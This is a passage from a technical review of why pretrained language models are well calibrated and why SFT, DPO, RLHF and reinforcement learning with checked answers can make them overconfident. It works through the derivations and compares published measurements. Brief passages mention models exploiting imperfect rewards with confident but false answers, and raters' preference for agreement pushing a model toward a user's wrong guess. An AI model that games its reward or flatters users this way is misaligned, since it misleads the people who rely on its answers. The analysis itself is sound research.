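where $g$ is the probability that the reply will end up with the most frequent meaning if the model writes that token next. In the example, $g$ is 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney", so their factors are 0.643 and 1. After "It's", the model goes on to Canberra three times out of four, so the factor is 0.732. The model therefore needs an estimate of where "It's" will lead before it has named any city. It also needs an estimate of $c$ before it writes anything, because $c$ determines the size of the correction.

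This leads to the main conjecture, that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. It does not have to predict which answer is correct, so a researcher can check the condition without an answer key, even though measuring calibration requires one.

The conjecture covers only the confidence in the most frequent answer. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect the whole list of probabilities to be calibrated, because the family of adjustments would then be too large for a model to learn.

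### Tests of the conjecture

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. They asked the models to answer with a phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. They sampled 50 replies per question and measured calibration with SmoothECE.

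Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. The style of the reply made little difference, as one would expect if calibration depends on meaning rather than wording. Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident.

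Released base and tuned models differ in many ways, so the paper also compares three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because SFT uses the same proper loss as pretraining and DPO does not. However, the comparison covers only one line of models. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training with a preference objective, but it doesn't imply that DPO must damage calibration.

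The most direct test of the conjecture used adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. For each GSM8K question, Nakkiran and colleagues collected 50 final answers from a base model and trained an adapter to give answers with the same frequencies, but without any working. They then measured how far the adapter's distribution was from the original model's on 2,000 held-out questions. They did this for five sizes of Qwen2.5 and all three reply styles, for a total of 15 cases.

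The base model was well calibrated where the adapter could predict the answers well. Prediction was poor and calibration error was high when models reasoned step by step, and also when the smallest model answered in sentences. This last case is useful evidence because it involved no reasoning. But most of the contrast comes from the reasoning cases, so some other effect of reasoning could explain much of the correlation. The test also covered only one model family and one set of questions.

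### Why step-by-step reasoning breaks the pattern

Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on both sets of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, their most frequent answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead. Suppose 30 of 50 solutions to a problem end in the correct answer and the other 20 contain slips that lead to many different numbers, so semantic confidence is 0.60. If the most frequent answer is right on 98 of 100 such problems, the model is underconfident by 0.38.

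A model could lower its loss by making solutions that end in 18 more likely. To do so, it would have to estimate at the start how often its reasoning will reach 18, and then which steps make that result more likely. It usually can't estimate these before the reasoning has produced an answer. The same base models were calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer immediately, so the poor calibration here is not due to the subject.

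The theory explains why calibration may fail here but not why the result is underconfidence. The underconfidence comes from voting among 50 solutions, which removes many independent errors and so raises accuracy without raising the share of the most frequent answer. In the example, a single solution drawn at random would be right about 60% of the time, so 0.60 would be an accurate confidence for a user who saw only one. Tuned models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

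### Earlier results on multiple-choice questions

Much of the earlier evidence about base models came from a 2022 Anthropic study by Kadavath and colleagues. They tested four pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large collaborative collection, as well as on exam questions from MMLU and tests of logic, reading and common misconceptions. They treated the probability a model gave to an option's letter as its confidence in that option, and computed ECE with ten equal-mass bins.

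In almost all cases, larger models were better calibrated. Calibration also improved when the prompt contained five worked examples. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, there was no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration, and the largest model was well calibrated even on logic questions that were hard for it. Nakkiran and colleagues did not find the same benefit from size, but they measured semantic confidence, so the two results do not conflict.

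Kadavath and colleagues also turned the BIG-Bench questions into true-or-false judgements about a correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

These results fit the proper-loss argument well. An option's letter is a single token, so the pretraining loss applies to it directly and the model does not need to predict the outcome of a longer reply. But the calibration was fragile. When "none of the above" replaced an option, the largest model chose it too rarely, and 20 worked examples did not improve its performance.

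### Questions unlike the training data

Strictly, the theorem applies only if the questions come from the distribution on which the model minimised its loss, and nobody pretrains a model on TriviaQA alone. But Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the training text is so large and varied that a model may behave as if it had trained on each question set.

A model that is calibrated only on average could still lower its loss. For example, it might give 70% confidence to equal numbers of trivia and mathematics questions, but be right on 60% of the trivia and 80% of the mathematics. The errors cancel overall, but the model could lower its loss by adjusting its confidence separately for each subject, provided it can tell them apart. Trivia and mathematics are easy to distinguish, but groups that differ in subtler ways may be harder.

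In an experiment by Kadavath and colleagues, a proper loss produced calibration on the kind of data used for training, but the calibration did not reliably carry over to other tasks. They trained models, again with cross-entropy, to predict the probability that they would answer a given question correctly. After training on TriviaQA, the larger models' predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On other tasks, such as arithmetic and writing programs, calibration was often poor, and the models were mostly underconfident. Calibration was especially bad on LAMBADA, a word-prediction task, where the predicted probabilities were uniformly low. Training on LAMBADA along with the other tasks fixed this.

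Other kinds of model have shown a milder version of this. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) studied BERT and RoBERTa, two earlier language models, on tasks such as detecting paraphrases. The models were calibrated on data similar to their task training data. On less familiar data, their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of baseline models, though they still benefited from label smoothing, which deliberately makes a model less certain.

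Results for recent base models also vary between question sets. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes tuned models' answers to questions and averages the probabilities that the corresponding base models assign to the tokens in each answer. The table gives the ECE of these averages, computed with ten equal-width bins.

| Base model | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions | SQuAD | MMLU |
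|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The large errors on the three middle sets don't refute the theory, because it concerns a model's semantic confidence in its own most frequent answer, while the errors were measured using average token probabilities for answers that another model wrote. The errors do show that good calibration on TriviaQA, a popular calibration test set, is weak evidence of good calibration on other factual questions.

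### Falsehoods and rare facts in the training text

Pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, even when the text is false. Suppose that 70% of the passages that say how much of their brain people use give the mythical figure of 10%. A model that minimises its loss will give "10%" a probability of 0.70. This is well calibrated as a prediction of the text, but on a test made up of such myths, the model would have a confidence of 0.70, an accuracy of zero and an ECE of 0.70.

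Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and would not count miscalibration there as evidence against their theory. Yet Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed lettered options. This may be because the format resembles an exam, and exam questions in the training text usually come with correct answers. If so, the prompt can affect whether a model's probabilities reflect what people commonly write or what is true.

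A calibrated model can also make errors when its training text is accurate. For example, a model that doesn't know a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates is perfectly calibrated but almost always wrong. Kalai and colleagues consider facts with no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. This extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A model could avoid these errors by always replying "I don't know", but its output would then not match the distribution of its training text.

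Some errors are harder to detect because the model gives them a high probability. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models sometimes give wrong answers with high certainty even when they can answer correctly, and that they repeat the same errors in different settings. A calibrated model should still get one in twenty answers wrong at 95% confidence, so these errors are evidence against calibration only if they are more frequent than that.

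### Long passages

A model's output can also become unlike its training data as errors build up. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) showed that entropy drifts upward as a result in GPT-2 and an older type of network.

Cao and colleagues cite a bound that allows a small error to grow with the length of the text. If a model's distribution has a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ from the true one, the entropy of its $t$-th token can differ from the log loss by as much as $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 0.11 for the first token and 1.01 for the hundredth. Low loss on human text therefore does not guarantee calibration over a long passage.

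They attribute the slow improvement of larger models to rare words. In their simplified model, generation goes off course after a token that appeared only once in training. The probability of producing such a token falls roughly as $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$, where $m$ is the number of training tokens and a larger $\alpha$ means that rare tokens make up less of the data. For ordinary text, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly helps. For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, close to the −0.3 they measured as models grew. Such errors have little room to build up in short answers, so a base model can be well calibrated on trivia and still drift when it writes an article.

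## Why preference tuning can raise overconfidence

Pretraining loss is lowest when the probability a model gives each answer matches how often that answer occurs. Preference tuning instead raises the probability of responses that people prefer, and this objective doesn't tie a response's probability to its chance of being correct. This explains why a tuned model might lose its calibration, but not why it would become overconfident rather than underconfident. Researchers have proposed several causes, which rest on some premises that have been proved and others that are guesses about how neural networks generalise.

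### Reward maximisation with a KL penalty

RLHF looks for the distribution $\pi$ over responses with the highest average reward $r$, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving. To find the best distribution, define

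$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds on this result, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves it in a different way. Training multiplies each response's probability under the reference distribution by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales.

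The reward model usually gets its rewards from the Bradley–Terry model of choice. Under this model, the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$. If 60% of raters prefer A, the rewards differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405. The odds of A against B after tuning are then

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

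With an even reference and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so A gets 98% of the probability. The table gives A's share for other values, also with an even reference.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

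Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the tuned model reproduces the raters' preferences only if $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model gives both answers equal probability. If 60% of raters prefer A and the reference model already gives A 80%, the tuned model's odds for A at $\beta = 1$ are 4 × 1.5, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of 86%.

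### When the tilt would preserve calibration

A jump from 50% to 98% isn't necessarily a mistake. Bayes' rule also multiplies odds by a factor, the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly new evidence favours one answer over the other. Suppose one of the two answers is correct and the reference model is calibrated. The tuned model will then be calibrated too if

$$\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta} = \ln \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid A \text{ is correct})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid B \text{ is correct})}$$

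The evidence here is what the raters' judgements show about which answer is right. It must also add to what the reference model's probabilities already reflect. If raters favour answer A for the same reasons that the reference model already gives it a higher probability, tilting the model towards A counts those reasons twice.

Suppose the reference model is evenly split between two answers on each of 100 questions, and the raters are split 60 to 40. With $\beta = 0.1$, the tuned model gives the raters' favourite 98%, because this setting counts their judgement ten times, as if ten independent sources had supplied it. If the favourite is right on 98 of the questions, the model is calibrated. If it is right on 60, the model is overconfident by 0.38, and if the raters went by style and their favourite is right on only 50, the model is overconfident by 0.48. The formula is the same in all three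 cases, so the tilt causes overconfidence only when $\beta$ is too small for the amount the raters know.

There is little reason to expect developers to choose the $\beta$ that gives good calibration. According to Zhao, they have to find $\beta$ by experiment, because the best value depends on the quality of the preference data and the reference model, and on how much change they want. None of these factors measures calibration. In principle, the model could also end up underconfident, which would happen with a large $\beta$ and very knowledgeable raters.

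Real training also only approximates the optimum. Developers often stop early, which Xiao and colleagues say reduces the distortion without removing it, because training still moves toward the same optimum. They add that reward models tend to overfit the comparisons they are trained on. An overfitted reward model exaggerates the differences between responses, and a larger $\beta$ would then correct the scale of the rewards. The derivation therefore shows the direction in which confidence shifts when $\beta$ is small and the evidence is weak, but it doesn't predict how overconfident any particular model will be.

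### The DPO margin

Direct preference optimization aims for the same optimum without a reward model. Solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. The unknown $Z$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is $\beta$ times a margin $m$, which measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred response $y_w$ and away from the rejected response $y_l$:

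$$m = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and minimises the negative logarithm of the result. With $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, the loss and its slope are

$$L(m) = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta m)$$

The loss's slope is negative at every finite margin, so if a pair appears with only one label, a larger margin always lowers the loss. Huang and colleagues found many near-certain errors in tuned models and explain them mainly by this effect. They consider pairs about a fact that the reference model doesn't know. Training on these pairs can keep lowering the loss by widening the margin, even though it cannot supply the missing knowledge.

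The push weakens quickly, though. It falls from half of $\beta$ when $\beta m$ is 0 to about 2% of $\beta$ at 4 and about 0.005% at 10. If training could adjust the margin directly, each further unit of $\beta m$ would eventually take about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. Unlimited growth is therefore a danger mainly in long runs that repeat the same pairs many times, where capping the margin had its largest effect in one trial.

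Disagreement between raters changes the result. If a share $q$ of the labels favours A and the rest favour B, the average loss for the pair and its slope are

$$L(m) = -q \log \sigma(\beta m) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-\beta m), \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = \beta\,\big[\sigma(\beta m) - q\big]$$

The slope is now zero where $\sigma(\beta m) = q$. For a 60/40 split and $\beta = 0.1$, this gives a margin of about 4.05, which multiplies the odds of A by 58. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the tuned model favors A by 98 to 2, the same ratio as in RLHF. Repeated labels keep the margin finite, but it can still be far too large for the model to be calibrated.

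Preference data sets usually contain only one label per pair. But a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so conflicting labels on similar prompts can act like repeated labels on one prompt, unless the network memorises each pair. Zhao notes that margins can keep growing when the labels are nearly separable, meaning that some setting of the weights satisfies almost all of them. A related method, IPO, avoids this by penalising the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, so the loss stops increasing the margin once it reaches the target. Unlimited growth is therefore a property of DPO's logistic loss that other ways of learning from preferences don't share. But IPO's target isn't tied to correctness either.

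### Larger margins and the probability of the chosen response

The margin depends only on two ratios, and many different changes in the responses' probabilities produce the same margin, so a larger margin does not necessarily mean that the chosen response has become more probable. In the table, the reference model gives each response a probability of 0.01, and all three outcomes have a margin of 4.6.

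| Outcome | Chosen response | Rejected response | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Chosen response rises | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.899 |
| Chosen response stays the same | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.990 |
| Both fall | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.995 |

The DPO loss is identical in the last three rows. Rafailov and colleagues describe the gradient as raising the likelihood of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one. It has a term for each, but both terms act on the same weights. Suppose the responses are "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney". The shared opening cancels out of the margin, so the margin depends only on the two city names. Because the network represents them similarly, an update that makes "Sydney" less likely may also make "Canberra" less likely. The lost probability then goes to continuations that no rater compared.

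This leaves a gap in two published arguments. *Know When You're Wrong* correctly notes that DPO depends only on relative probabilities, not absolute ones, but then argues that the model must become overconfident in preferred outputs. That conclusion doesn't follow for free text. Huang and colleagues argue that as the margin between two responses grows, the lead of the model's top token also grows and entropy falls to zero. This assumes that the network widens the margin by scaling up its final logits, which is plausible, but the network could also widen it in other ways.

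When only two responses are possible, raising the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one also raises its probability, because the two probabilities sum to one. A true-or-false question is close to this case if the probabilities of the two answers are renormalised. In free text, whether tuning raises confidence in an answer also depends on how the probability of other responses changes, which the loss does not specify. Zhao recommends monitoring the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses as well as the model's accuracy on preferences, so a developer can at least detect when both likelihoods fall.

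### Preference collapse and option letters

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for extreme cases in which the tuned model virtually ignores a minority preference. Their formula predicts that, with a perfect reward model and $\beta = 0.1$, any response that more than 70% of raters prefer gets over 99% of the probability. It also predicts collapse when the reference model gives one of two responses almost no probability, because that response's probability stays near zero after tuning unless the reward difference is very large.

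To see whether reference models are that lopsided, they generated two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and with OPT-1.3B, a small older model, and computed the first response's share of the pair's total probability. The shares were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that differences in length cause this, because longer responses have lower sequence probabilities. The KL penalty can preserve this imbalance, which exists before preference tuning starts, but only the amplification by a small $\beta$ can explain why a model would become more confident about facts during tuning.

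The same study replaced the KL penalty with a term that mostly rewards variety and makes the optimal model match the raters' preferences. On Llama-2-7B, the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57, which supports the claim that the penalty contributes to the mismatch. But a model that matched its raters perfectly would still assign 60% probability to a false answer if 60% of them preferred it.

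In a later paper by an overlapping group, *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) link collapse to calibration. They argue that collapse on pairs of responses carries over to multiple-choice tests, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. They report top-answer ECEs of 0.14 to 0.20 for four tuned models, using renormalised letter probabilities and ten bins on a mixture of three question sets. However, they chose these models partly for their poor calibration, and the official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated in their tests. The figures therefore show that tuned models can be overconfident about letters, but are weak evidence of how common this is.

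Collapse on responses may cause the overconfidence about letters, but this is a hypothesis. The tilt raises the probability of "B" over "C" only if the reward model scores "B" higher, and a reward model that cannot distinguish the correct letter should score them about equally. The hypothesis therefore requires the network to have learned from other prompts to sharpen its output distributions in general. Doubling every logit, for example, would turn letter probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 into 0.69, 0.25, 0.03 and 0.03 with no new information about the question. Nobody has derived such general sharpening from the preference objective.

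Overconfidence about answer letters can also begin before preference tuning. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) applied supervised fine-tuning to Llama, Gemma and Mistral models using the Tulu 3 instruction dataset, and found that calibration on the MMLU exam questions got worse. They suggest that fine-tuning makes a model's internal features less varied, and they cite a theorem in which less varied features loosen an upper bound on calibration error for unfamiliar data. A looser bound allows a larger error but doesn't imply one, so this explanation is possible but unproven.

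Huang, Lu and Zeng's finding that SFT harms calibration seems to contradict *Know When You're Wrong*, which reports well-calibrated confidence after SFT. The results may differ because *Know When You're Wrong* used SFT examples from the same seven tasks as its test, while Huang, Lu and Zeng trained on general instructions and tested on exam questions. A proper loss should produce calibration on data like the training data. If the choice of data explains the difference, researchers who compare a base model with a finished assistant can mistakenly attribute damage from SFT to preference tuning.

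### Assertive answers and agreement with the user

Another group of explanations concerns which responses earn high rewards, rather than how training uses those rewards. In Anthropic's Electoral College example, a preference model favoured a fluent but inaccurate account, which suggests that confident wording can earn a high reward. Huang and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024) for the premise that people prefer assertive completions, and Zhao lists confident but false answers among the ways a model can exploit an imperfect reward. But raters sometimes prefer caution. In Zhao's example of a comparison, a rater chooses a careful medical answer over a shorter one that leaves out an important caveat. An experiment that varies only the confidence stated in a response tests more directly whether reward models favour confidence.

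Even if raters prefer assertive wording, training on their preferences may not change a model's probabilities for its answers. Suppose that, when asked which planet has the most moons, a model says Saturn 60% of the time and Jupiter 40%, and hedges equally often with either answer. Training away the hedges makes the text sound more certain but leaves the split at 60 to 40, so the model's semantic confidence stays the same.

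The result is different if hedging reflects doubt. Suppose the model words its answer firmly 80% of the time when it says Saturn but only 20% of the time when it says Jupiter. Firm Saturn replies then make up 48% of all replies, and firm Jupiter replies make up 8%. If training removes every hedged reply, Saturn's share rises from 60% to 86%, even though raters never rewarded the choice of planet. A preference for firm wording can therefore raise semantic confidence when the base model hedges more on the answers it gives less often.

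Raters' preference for agreement can raise a model's confidence in a wrong answer. Suppose a user guesses that the answer is Jupiter, and 60% of raters prefer replies that agree. With $\beta = 0.1$, tuning raises the model's probability for Jupiter from 40% (odds of 2:3) to 97% (about 38:1). That would be calibrated only if users' guesses were right 97% of the time. This is the evidence condition from the KL derivation, with the user's opinion as the evidence and the raters' preference for agreement as its weight.

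A model can also overgeneralise from preference pairs. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) tested how often a model recognised its own errors when it checked its work. The original model flagged 67.8% of them. After DPO, accuracy rose, but the share of errors flagged fell to 44.7% for a version trained on forward reasoning and 46.3% for one trained on backward verification. One explanation the paper gives is that the preference data marked chosen responses as correct, and the model generalised this into approving answers it should have doubted. The paper also suggests reduced output diversity and a low sampling temperature, and the experiment doesn't separate the three explanations. The share of errors flagged also leaves out false alarms, which may become less frequent when a model flags fewer answers.

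### Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues blame hallucination partly on how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, so a model that maximises its score always guesses. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses three points. Guessing at 80% confidence then gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and guessing at 70% loses 0.2, so the model scores best by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds 75%.

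A model that always guesses could still be calibrated if it gave its guesses low confidence. But training a model to guess can make it overconfident by moving probability from "I don't know" to the guesses. Suppose a model says "I don't know" 60% of the time, gives one name 25% of the time and another 15%, and the first name is right on a quarter of such questions. If training removes "I don't know" and keeps the ratio between the names the same, their probabilities become 62.5% and 37.5%. The first name is still right only a quarter of the time, so the model is now overconfident in it by 37.5 percentage points, even though training did not reward certainty itself.

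The argument also depends on developers choosing models and training recipes by their benchmark scores, because benchmarks are not a training objective. It applies to reinforcement learning with checked answers without this assumption, because the simplest reward has the same form as the benchmark score.

### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

Suppose a calibrated model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible answers to a question. If it samples its reply, its chance of being right is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38. If it always gives the first answer, the chance is 0.5. An automatic checker therefore gives a higher average reward to a model that puts all its probability on its best guess. That guess is still right only half the time, but its probability has risen from 0.5 to 1, so the model is now overconfident by 0.5. A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ would hold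 the probability at 0.91, still far above 0.5.

*Know When You're Wrong* describes how the common algorithms produce overconfidence. Proximal policy optimization and the related GRPO weight each update by an answer's advantage, which is how much better it did than expected. An answer with even a slight advantage keeps gaining probability. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the better of two answers by 1.1, an even split becomes 99 to 1 after about 48 rounds. The algorithms limit the size of each update, but without a KL penalty nothing limits the total change. The final stage of Olmo 3's training had no such penalty.

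Whether accuracy rises with confidence depends on what the probability was spread over before tuning. The table compares four invented cases in which the share of the model's most frequent answer rises from 0.60 to 1. The questions are new, and no checker is available to correct the model.

| Kind of question | Most frequent answer right, before | Most frequent answer right, after | Single reply right, before → after | Overconfidence, before → after |
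|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact with two candidate answers | 60% | 60% | 52% → 60% | 0.00 → 0.40 |
| Mathematics with scattered slips | 98% | 98% | 59% → 98% | −0.38 → 0.02 |
| Common misconception | 0% | 0% | 40% → 0% | 0.60 → 1.00 |
| Skill that training improves | 60% | 95% | 52% → 95% | 0.00 → 0.05 |

In the mathematics row, sharpening improves calibration because it removes the random slips that make base models underconfident when they reason step by step. The model's best answer improves only in the last row. In the first row, the accuracy of single replies rises by eight points, which a developer might mistake for new knowledge, but the training only stopped the model from giving its second choice.

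Some published figures fit this picture of sharpening. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 1, its ECE equals its error rate. *Know When You're Wrong* measured renormalised label probabilities on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how an everyday scene continues. Gemma 3 4B had an error rate of 0.369 and an ECE of 0.357, and Qwen3 4B had an error rate of 0.204 and an ECE of 0.182. Both models' ECEs are close to what they would be if the models were fully confident in every answer. GLM4 9B had an error rate of 0.167 but an ECE of only 0.016, so the pattern doesn't hold for every released model. These are single measurements of released models, so they cannot show at which stage the sharpening occurred.

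### Whether a tuned model's probabilities are beliefs

One objection to everything above is that a tuned model is a policy, a rule for choosing responses, so there's no reason to expect its probabilities to equal its chances of being correct. A doctor who thinks treatment A has a 60% chance of being the better one should recommend it to every such patient, and isn't overconfident for doing so. Similarly, a model that always gives its best guess may simply be choosing well. On this view, calling the model overconfident confuses how often it picks an answer with its confidence that the answer is correct.

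The objection describes the RLHF objective correctly. At the optimum, the probability of a response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on reward, so it is partly a prediction and partly a choice. This distinction also affects which confidence score to use. Sequence probability and semantic confidence measure how often the model writes something, and a good policy would sharpen that distribution. If the model keeps its beliefs separate from its choices, P(True) should reveal those beliefs, because it is measured by asking the model whether the answer is correct.

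The evidence gives the objection little support. *Know When You're Wrong* measured P(True) on TriviaQA, using the probability a model gives to "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. Gemma 3 4B was right on 53% of the questions and had an ECE of 0.411, while Qwen3 30B was right on 73% and had an ECE of 0.181. So asking about correctness did not recover a well-calibrated belief. One could reply that training has also rewarded or discouraged the response "Yes", and that the belief might survive somewhere in the network that no prompt reaches. Even if it does, that would be of little help to anyone who has only the model's outputs.

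People and software use these probabilities as confidence, whether they began as beliefs or as choices. The same paper built a question-answering system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence is low. The system achieved 95% of the possible gain in accuracy on TriviaQA with 58% of the lookups. If tuning had pushed the model's confidence close to 1 on questions it gets wrong, such a system would skip the lookups it most needs.

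## What measurements before and after tuning show

The best-known measurement is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes reliability diagrams for the pretrained and post-trained models on a subset of the MMLU exam questions. ECE was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. Average accuracy on the multiple-choice parts of a range of professional and school exams was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after, so tuning changed the model's confidence far more than its knowledge.

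The diagrams pool the probabilities of all four options, which makes the ECE of 0.074 look small. GPT-4 answered 86.4% of MMLU questions correctly. A model with that accuracy that was completely certain of every answer would have a pooled ECE of only 0.068. If the subset was about as hard as the whole test, the post-trained model was almost completely certain of its answers.

OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it trained GPT-4, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase in calibration error came from SFT and how much from RLHF, or rule out that a difference in prompts caused some of it.

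Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in nine later reports, including those on DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS, Olmo 3 and the main commercial models. They describe their review as illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases. The developers of several of these model families have released both the base and the tuned weights, so outsiders can compare calibration before and after tuning themselves. Most of the evidence comes from such open models, few of which have more than 70 billion parameters.

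### Base and tuned models on multiple-choice questions

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares the base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU. The researchers gave the base model a plain prompt ending in "Answer:" and read the probabilities of the four letters. They gave the tuned model the same plain prompt, and then the question in its chat template, which marks the user's and assistant's turns. The table shows the ECE in each case, computed with ten equal-width bins, and the tuned model's error rate.

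| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template | Error rate, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 0.271 |

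Tuning raised ECE by an average of 0.131 when the prompt was held fixed, and adding the chat template to the tuned models raised it by another 0.027. Accuracy also rose at these two steps, by 3.7 and 1.1 percentage points. The design separates the effect of the weights from that of the prompt format fairly well, although a plain prompt differs from the format used to train the chat models. It can't separate the effect of SFT from that of preference tuning, because the tuned models had been through every stage.

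The paper describes its ECE and Brier score as covering all four options, as in OpenAI's diagrams. But on that definition, Gemma 3 4B's Brier score could not exceed about 0.36 at 58% accuracy, and the paper gives 0.416. The figures make sense if they cover only the chosen answer, but then they are not comparable with GPT-4's.

The test set also seems to have been small. Fifteen of the eighteen accuracies in the paper are whole multiples of 1/285, which would be consistent with five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. On 285 questions, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of roughly 0.05. The base models may therefore be better calibrated than they look, and the increase in ECE from 0.057 to 0.080 for Llama 3.1 70B could be noise. The increases for Qwen3 4B and the two Gemma models are much too large to be noise.

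### How the prompt can hide the damage

Base models need more help than tuned ones to answer in the right format, and this can distort a comparison. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared base Llama and Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with two tuned families, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, on seven sets of questions. It used the probability of the chosen letter without renormalising it.

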